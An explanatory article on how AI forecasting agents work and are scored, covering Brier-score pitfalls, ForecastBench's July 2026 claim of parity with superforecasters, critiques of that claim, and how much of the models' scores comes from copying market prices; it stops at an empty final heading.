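# How reliable forecasting agents are over long horizons, and why agents are hard to evaluate in open-ended domains

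## Forecasting agents, their scores, and two meanings of a long horizon

A forecasting agent uses a large language model to research a question about the future and answer with a probability. The model reads and reasons, while the program around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, a search tool and sometimes a calculator or a memory file, and determines when the work ends. People use these agents for questions that no statistical series covers well, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill or a company will release a product before June. Forecasters call this judgmental forecasting.

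Forecasting agents can be compared with two benchmarks from research on human judgment, superforecasters and prediction markets. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi offer contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, so a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability for the event. By the summer of 2026, the agents had come close to both. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the best humans and the best bots as "too close to clearly tell apart". Most of the evidence for that judgment comes from questions that resolve (are settled by a recorded outcome) within weeks or months. How well the judgment holds over longer periods depends on how the agents work and what their scores measure.

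### From a question to a probability

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a forecasting agent if a language model contributes to a scored prediction about something nobody has yet observed. A question about an event must specify the event, the criterion that will settle it and the settlement date. The agent repeatedly picks an action, such as a search, and adds the result to what it has gathered, until it makes a forecast. Agency in this sense is a matter of degree, and a system that calls a model once and uses no tools is at the low end.

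*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, includes part of the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 produced for a question about the bond market. The question was whether the total return of the ICE BofA US Corporate Index, which tracks corporate debt issued in the United States, would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. It names a published index and two dates, so there is little room for dispute about the answer. Both dates had passed when the researchers ran the test, which made it a backtest. The system had to work only from material dated 21 July or earlier, and any later information that slipped in (temporal leakage) would have invalidated the result.

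In *Hindcast* (2026), a system for replaying prediction markets, the simplest forecasting prompt contains little more than the question, the resolution criteria, a cutoff date and a request for a probability. A longer version has one stage that searches for evidence and writes a report, and a second that turns the report into a forecast.

In the Bridgewater system, several copies of the agent, usually ten, research the same question separately. Each copy writes its own searches and uses what it finds to write the next, so the copies can end up with quite different evidence. In the printed run on the bond question, the model relied on the historical record, in which the index, or close substitutes for it, had risen in roughly 61% of months. Its initial estimate was 62%. It then counted bond income as a small point in favour, and thin summer trading and the chance that the Federal Reserve would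 sound reluctant to cut interest rates as points against, and settled on 60%.

A supervisor agent then reads the reasoning of all the copies, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them. It returns a revised probability and labels its confidence high, medium or low. The system uses the revised probability only when confidence is high, and otherwise uses the plain average.

The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models shade their forecasts towards 50%, so the system pushes the number outwards again by Platt scaling:

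p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3, or about 1.73.

The correction leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged, moves 60% to 67% and moves 90% to 98%. It helps only if the original forecast was on the right side of 50%, which it was here, since the index rose and the question resolved yes.

Other designs differ mainly in how they turn evidence into a probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) objects that agents often pile up findings in prose and then attach a probability with no visible calculation. Its agent first derives a base probability from a quantitative model where one fits the question, such as a model of share-price returns, and then adjusts the odds with a multiplier for each piece of outside news. A base of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. If a piece of news is one and a half times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no, the odds rise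 to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of news are independent given the outcome, so the agent has to revise, merge or drop those that share a cause. The multipliers are still the model's guesses, so the method's main benefit is that people can inspect the forecast line by line.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the agent maintains a probability and a structured summary of the evidence while it searches. The system in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) writes an outside view, an inside view and a contrarian view, then averages the three in log-odds. The model criticises this average before giving its final probability.

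A forecasting agent of any design gets no feedback during its work on whether its prediction is right, whereas a coding agent can at least run its code. Xu and colleagues point out that a check inside a forecasting run can catch a malformed answer or an inconsistent argument but cannot verify the prediction.

### Lead time and task length

In writing about forecasting agents, "horizon" can mean either lead time or task length. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Task length is the amount of work in a task, measured in agent steps or in the hours a skilled person would need.

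A forecast with a very long lead time can take hardly any work. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes asking an agent from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may share the same mistake, and nobody will learn the outcome for about fourteen years.

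*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case. It replayed the news of January to March 2026, day by day, to agents that could revise their forecasts on 330 questions as they went. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 took 3,700 turns in a single run, but no question stayed open for longer than 94 days.

The same benchmark can have a short horizon in one sense and a long one in the other. Goel and colleagues list a "horizon length" for about a dozen benchmarks, apparently measured in interaction steps, and give ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, a length of 1. Alur and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, list resolution dates for it as late as December 2050. Questions with a long lead time test knowledge of how the world changes, while long tasks test whether an agent can keep accurate notes and consistent judgment over thousands of steps. Success at a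 long task is weak evidence that an agent can forecast events in 2040.

### The Brier score and its relatives

Most studies of forecasting agents use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Evaluators average the squared error over all questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The 60% forecast on the bond index scored 0.16, and Platt scaling would have lowered that to 0.11.

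The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. A forecaster who believes q and reports f has an expected score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when the report matches the belief, and the second comes from uncertainty in the event and doesn't depend on the report.

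Plain accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. It is not a strictly proper score, because an honest forecast earns the best expected score, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%. For example, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit. Accuracy also depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so a perfect record on whether the sun will rise shows no forecasting skill.

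Squared probabilities are awkward to read, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a rescaling:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the Index, a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, and always answering 50% earns 50. The Index is not the percentage of correct answers, because a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores 51. According to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a post by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, ForecastBench introduced the Index as its main metric in March 2026.

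The Index was first presented as proper too, but readers showed that it is not. On a single question, it reduces to the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected the post and calculated that this incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears once there are ten independent questions. The rankings on ForecastBench did not change, because it averages the scores before converting them to the Index.

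A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, such as the market price:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A skill of zero means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. In the results that Alur and colleagues report, their system's skill depends heavily on the choice of questions. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.0753 and the market price 0.0965, a skill of 0.22. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the price 0.1106, a skill of −0.14. The first figure also overstates the system's skill, because the system was given the market price. Without the price it scored 0.085, a skill of about 0.12.

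Goel and colleagues set the zero point differently, so that making no prediction scores 0. Their agents write their own lists of possible answers, and the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. An agent scores 0.91 if it puts 70% on the right answer and nothing on any other, and −0.49 if it puts the 70% on a wrong answer instead.

### Where good scores mislead

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds. A better-informed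 forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This second forecast is far more useful, but it is less well calibrated, because one of the five front-runners succeeds, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 do.

The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other. But both figures look superb beside the 0.25 of a coin-tosser, and neither reflects much skill. Someone who knows only the base rate b of a kind of event, meaning how often it happens, expects a score of b(1 − b), which is tiny when events are rare. Averages over questions with different base rates inherit the problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance:

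| Forecaster | Even-odds half | 5% half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on the rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Modest skill on the even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

A forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events scores worse than one with a moderate edge on even-odds questions, even though the rare events might include the disasters that people most want to foresee. A skill score corrects this ranking only if evaluators compute it separately for each half of the test. The first forecaster then has a skill of 1 on the rare events, and the second has a skill of 0.4 on the even-odds questions. Over the pooled test, their skills are 0.16 and 0.34, which again wrongly ranks the first forecaster below the second.

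Real question sets show the same spread. On Polymarket questions that resolved in April and May 2026, the agent that Cao and colleagues built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.0950 on stocks, compared with the market's 0.1265, and 0.2517 on sports, compared with the market's 0.2540. The agent clearly beat the market on stocks and barely beat it on sports. But most of the gap between the agent's two scores comes from the subject matter, so its overall average would shift with the share of sports questions.

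### The same average with a different spread

Reliability is how dependably a system performs across repeated runs, changed conditions and time, which an average score can hide. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that mean accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

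Suppose two agents answer the same question many times, and the event happens. One forecasts 50% on every run and scores 0.25. The other forecasts 90% on half its runs and 30% on the rest, for scores of 0.01 and 0.49, which also average 0.25. A person who consults the second agent once may prepare for the event or ignore it, depending on the run. Averaging the second agent's forecasts gives 60%, which scores 0.16. Because the score squares the error, the mean of several forecasts can never score worse than the mean of their separate scores.

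Alur and colleagues measured the effect of combining and correcting forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better. A single run scored 0.1182, and averaging the forecasts from ten runs improved the score to 0.1140. Applying Platt scaling to the average improved it further to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had given. When a language model read the ten forecasts and wrote a final one without further searching, it scored 0.1168, worse than simple averaging, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model that could search scored 0.1125. A published score may therefore be based on the corrected average of ten runs, while a user who runs the model once gets less accurate and more variable forecasts.

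Small models' forecasts vary noticeably between runs. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports a control in which a forecaster built on a model with 7 billion parameters answered the same questions twice with different random seeds. The two answers differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of the forecasts flipped, although each answer was the median of five samples.

### An answer key that arrives late

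Validity is how well a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Polymarket's questions are disproportionately about cryptocurrency prices and sports results, so a good score there is good evidence that an agent can forecast similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast a war or a new technology. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

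A task is open-ended when the agent must decide what to do and no complete list of correct results exists in advance, as in most research projects. Goel and colleagues call their simulation open-ended because agents choose which questions to forecast and when. But each question has one recorded answer.

Forecasting appeals to evaluators because the recorded answer comes from real events, so nobody has to write a solution beforehand or grade an essay. An outcome that does not yet exist also cannot be in a model's training data. Paleka and colleagues describe the best test as asking a forecaster unresolved questions and scoring the answers as events unfold, but this can take months or years.

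Each question also yields only one outcome. A 70% forecast may have been right even if the event doesn't happen, and it takes a large set of questions to tell. If a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance on each of 64 independent questions, luck alone typically moves the average score by about 0.02. Alur and colleagues scored their system on 64 markets that were open when it made its forecasts. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111, but they could not statistically distinguish the two.

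Questions are also not independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who faces many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, a large share of which depend on the coming presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A forecaster who treats one winner as certain has roughly an even chance of an outstanding score on the whole set, and so a better chance of finishing first than the honest forecaster. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because honest forecasts maximize the expected score but not necessarily the chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted arranging the answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

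## ForecastBench and the claim that AI matches superforecasters

All ForecastBench questions concern events that have not yet happened when the systems answer, so temporal leakage, which can spoil a backtest, does not affect the results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and describes it as the only one that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched the humans. Doubts about the claim concern the human forecasts, which date from July 2024, and the market prices that participants receive with the questions.

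The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026 to replace the old ones, but it appears not to have published any results from that round by the end of November. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites ForecastBench as evidence that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

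### How a round works

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people trade on events or post forecasts. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 account of the benchmark by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from fixed templates and public records such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and ACLED, a database of conflict and protest. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period of the year to late September.

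Forecasters make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sets these dates at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and at one, three, five and ten years after the deadline.

ForecastBench's software picks the questions ten days before the deadline and records the price of each market question. Teams receive the question file at midnight and must return their answers before the day ends (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). The parity claim comes from the tournament leaderboard, where each market question includes the recorded price, by then ten days old. Teams there may use any tools, so they can also look up the current price. A separate baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or the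 price.

A new system enters the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that they needed about that much data for a reliable estimate. Until then, it appears on a preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions and where early rankings can reverse. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

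### How the scores allow for difficulty

The superforecasters and the current AI systems answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty.

On a market question, the measure of difficulty is the Brier score of the market price itself, taken on the day of the deadline:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

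Suppose the market price was 30% and the event happened. The market scores 0.49. A system that forecast 40% scores 0.36, so its adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49, or −0.13. A negative score means the system did better than the market. If the price was 95% and the event happened, a system that forecast 90% gets 0.01 − 0.0025, or +0.0075, slightly worse than the market.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster term and a question term, all estimated together (two-way fixed effects). Humans and new systems are then compared indirectly, using older models. If the superforecasters beat model A by 0.02 in 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.02 in 2025, the method rates B equal to the superforecasters, although B and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge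 that they compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters in this way.

The chain holds only if model A was equally good in both years. A model's knowledge goes out of date, which would make A weaker in 2025 and B look better than it is. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Dominus is a pseudonymous analyst who worked through the benchmark's code and data in August 2026 and published the analysis code.

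The overall score is the plain average of the market score and the dataset score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much toward their overall score as each dataset question.

### The parity claim

When ForecastBench began, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001) and that the leading models did about as well as the median public forecast. In October 2025, superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against the best model's 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Early in 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues repeated the projection using the Brier Index, on which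 superforecasters led 70.6 to 67.9, and got May 2027.

The announcement came on 16 July 2026, earlier than both projections but within both intervals. The leading system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

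The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for claiming a difference.

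A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The institute similarly cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than beating them, and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between those predictions and the present becomes less reliable with time.

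The claim also covers only short lead times. Dominus calls Cassi's entry Cassi-2026-05-10 and says it first appeared above the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, exactly 50 days after 10 May. If Cassi made its first forecasts on 10 May, the only results available when the institute published its claim were for 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts and for market questions that resolved within about ten weeks. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts will not come due until July 2027. ForecastBench collects forecasts for dates up to ten years away, but the parity claim provides no evidence about accuracy at long range.

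An earlier claim of parity was based on a backtest of two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, in which the AI system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, did not treat such results as conclusive and called for live tests. The July claim is based on a live test on the AI side.

Some human forecasters accept the broad conclusion. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says the best models are now close to the best humans. A year earlier, he thought they could not compete. He regards the recent results as exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

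### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, replied on 24 July in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the institute had compared continually improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. Thirty-nine superforecasters had answered once, on 21 July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment normally has its forecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The trials come from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme from which superforecasting grew.

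These are good reasons to think ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do under good conditions. Good Judgment had earlier said that about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, compared with at least 16 on even its smallest commercial orders. It had also pointed out that developers now know the templates behind the dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, while the superforecasters were seeing those questions for the first time.

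Another objection is that the comparison favors the superforecasters. Under a copy of the institute's post *How well can large language models predict the future* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so the average superforecaster is probably less accurate than the superforecaster score on the leaderboard. The complaint applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

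The institute emphasised Cassi's result on market questions because it considered them a good test of judgment about novel events. Good Judgment also disputes this. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both.

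As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The newspaper's AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that in September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score. The test was also a backtest, and it was small because the Federal Reserve meets only about eight times a year.

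Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether AI matches superforecasters. The institute itself acknowledges the weakness that Good Judgment criticizes in the old baseline. But there is only Good Judgment's word that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work, and it concedes that the sample is small. Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each of its contests, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead held by Metaculus's professional forecasters was too small to be statistically significant.

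### The score for repeating the market price

Dominus asked how well a participant would do by submitting the market price and nothing else. The answer follows from the scoring rule. After averaging a forecaster's adjusted scores on market questions, the leaderboard adds a constant C, so that the result resembles an ordinary Brier score, and converts it to the Brier Index:

Market index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

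C is the average Brier score of the market price over all resolved market questions. On 11 August 2026 it was 0.0769.

A participant who submitted the price from the day of the deadline would have an adjusted score of exactly zero, because the score subtracts the error of that price. Their index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.26. But the price in the question file is ten days older and therefore less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, a difference of 0.0076. Submitting the older price would give an index of 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.93.

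| Forecaster | Adjusted score (lower is better) | Market index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Repeats the price on the deadline | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, entry of May 2026 | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Repeating the market price shown with each question scores about 71 on the market index, so the index's useful range starts there. Always answering 50% scores far lower, but no serious participant has to start from 50% when the price is provided. The superforecasters score 4.67 points above the repeat-the-price baseline, and Cassi scores 5.67 points above it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 are at or below this baseline, so about three-quarters would have done at least as well by submitting the price unchanged.

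### Beating the market after 527 tests

Dominus also tested whether each entry did better or worse than the market. The test used a bootstrap, which randomly resampled an entry's resolved questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, to measure how much its average adjusted score varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better.

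Dominus describes the 442 as forecasters who did worse than the price they received, but the test compared them with the price on the day of the deadline, which was not in the question file. An entry that copied the price in the file would have an expected adjusted score of +0.0076 and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse than the market. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or slightly improved on the price they saw. The 527 also probably include runs in which ForecastBench withheld the price from its own models. Some entries had resolved answers to as many as 3,076 questions, so the test can detect quite small deficits.

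Even so, most of the deficit is real. A market price already combines the information of many traders, so departing from it without good reason adds error. When ForecastBench's own models were given the price, their median index was 68.1, lower than the 70.93 they would have scored by repeating it.

The correction for multiple tests matters most at the top of the table. If 527 forecasters with no edge over the market each took a test with a 2.5% chance of a false success, about 13 would appear to beat it. Most of the 527 entries are clearly worse than the market, so Dominus counted only the 90 that could plausibly match it. Chance alone would produce about two apparent winners among those 90, and there were two: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

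Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.0001, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Cassi's 0.004 is about 40 times the first threshold, and no later p-value meets its threshold either. In the other direction, so many entries were far below the market that p-values later in the ranking faced much looser thresholds, and 442 entries were significantly below the market.

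The conclusion that Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market depends on whether they count as two results found by searching 527 entries or as two hypotheses stated beforehand. Dominus prefers the second view and reports uncorrected p-values for both, because the institute had named Cassi and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters weeks earlier. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute chose it for being at the top of the leaderboard, and much of the same data went into Dominus's test. The best of several hundred entries is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so Cassi's edge needs confirmation on questions that resolve later.

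### Parity with humans and skill beyond the price

The institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, while Dominus compared both with the market. These comparisons can give completely different results. If every human and every system had copied the market price in the file, they would all have tied at 70.93 without adding any information to the price. A system could also add a great deal of information to the price and still score worse than the humans.

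In the August data, both Cassi and the superforecasters have better average scores than the market, which suggests that they don't appear equal merely because both copy it. But the intervals are wide. Dominus puts the superforecasters' adjusted score between −0.0354 and −0.0016, and Cassi's between −0.0403 and −0.0055. If the two errors are independent, the true difference on market questions could be anything from a superforecaster lead of about 0.02 to a Cassi lead of about 0.03. The results on the market half of the benchmark therefore don't rule out a superforecaster lead as large as the 0.017 overall lead from early 2026, which the institute considered substantial.

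The comparison also measures the superforecasters' edge against market prices from July 2024 and Cassi's against prices from 2026. If markets became more accurate in between, Cassi's edge was harder to achieve than the superforecasters', and easier if they became less accurate.

A forecaster who scores worse than the market but notices facts that traders have missed may still improve the market price when the two forecasts are averaged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) looked for this kind of contribution across 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found almost none from frontier language models and no increase with scale, while the superforecasters' contribution in the one round that included them was at least ten times larger. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it appeared on 13 June, before Cassi's May entry reached the leaderboard.

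### How the human score fell when no forecast changed

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. On the 57 resolved questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score stayed at about −0.0173.

The constant C had risen by 36.9%, from about 0.0561 to 0.0769, because as more questions resolved, the pool came to include more that the market had gotten wrong. The same adjusted score therefore gave 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)), or 80.3, in April and 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)), or 75.6, in August.

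C is the same for every entry on a given day, so it cannot change the order of the market column, but it makes comparisons between dates misleading. In April, Good Judgment reported that humans led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8. In August, Cassi led the humans by 76.6 to 75.6. The AI systems overtook the humans by improving, but the change in C makes it look as if the humans got much worse and the best AI barely improved. The best AI went from slightly worse than the market, at about +0.002, to better than the market, at −0.0220. With April's value of C, Cassi's August score would have been about 81.5.

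Dominus's reconstruction agrees with the institute's descriptions of its method. Bastani and colleagues had already said that market prices measure the difficulty of market questions and that the price in the prompt is usually about ten days old. The institute also told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the newer price because those entries have tools and can look it up. Putting the superforecasters' adjusted score into the formula gives 75.58, which matches the published 75.6. The original paper by Karger and colleagues is a poor guide to the current leaderboard because it used plain Brier scores, without the difficulty adjustment or the Index.

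The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This supports using the adjustment to rank many forecasters, but a ranking that is good overall can still put two adjacent forecasters in the wrong order.

Dominus found that an edge over the market is easier to gain on hard questions. When the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit. The comparison assumes that the edge is equally easy to gain on easy and hard questions, so it would favor a group that happened to receive more hard ones. The superforecasters did receive a different mix, but correcting for it moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

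### Copying the crowd

Language models score much higher on ForecastBench's market questions when they are given the market price from the question file. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median market index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Much of an ordinary model's market score therefore comes from the crowd's forecast.

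Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the top model on market questions, was mostly copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 outranked newer models on market questions because it copied prices. This also helped its overall rank, since market questions make up half of the overall score.

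Some later entries also closely match market prices. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries in August 2026, Dominus found one with 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price, and another with 58%. Close agreement is easy when a market is nearly certain, and half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The figures also don't show how an entry arrived at its forecasts, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. A system might have copied the price in the file, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar answer by itself.

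The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". It is sensible for a forecaster to check the market and agree with it, and an agent that does this is useful to someone who only wants the best available probability. Copying becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence of the agent's own judgment, because the agent will have no price to copy on questions that no market covers.

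The original benchmark scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast, so a system could get a nearly perfect score by looking up the crowd's number. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues proposed giving every system the market price and scoring only its improvement over the crowd. The adjusted score now does most of what they asked for, since a forecaster who matches the deadline price gets zero. Dominus recommends that the institute mark on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the crowd.

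### What the questions are about

A forecaster's rank also depends on the subjects in the question set. Paleka and colleagues reprinted a table of topics from the 2024 version of ForecastBench, in which more than half of the questions (3,353 of 6,402) fell under security and defence. Nearly all of those (3,220) were automatic questions from ACLED, such as whether the number of protests in a country would rise by a given percentage. These test whether a forecaster can extrapolate a count. Of the 2,027 questions from markets, only 133 concerned security and defence, while 551 concerned sports.

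The table describes the pool from which ForecastBench drew its questions, but the rounds were more balanced. Karger and colleagues sampled equally from each source, and then as evenly as they could across topics within it, so ACLED had far less weight in a round than in the pool. But this sampling could not add subjects that the sources lacked. In the 2024 pool, every question on politics and government came from a market, and all 3,220 ACLED questions followed a template.

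Forecasters on ForecastBench also give only the probability of a yes, not a range of values for something like next year's inflation, although the institute planned to add questions of that type in autumn 2026. The leaderboard does not show how well a system predicts the effects of a decision, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

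## Live tournaments and betting markets

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus instead has people and forecasting agents, which it calls bots, answer the same new questions, and it hides the people's answers so that the bots cannot copy them. People led in all six of the comparisons Metaculus had published by December 2026, by a wide margin until mid-2025 and by very little in 2026. In a separate open contest that ended in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. Some developers bet on prediction markets using their agents' forecasts and report large profits.

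### Professionals against bots

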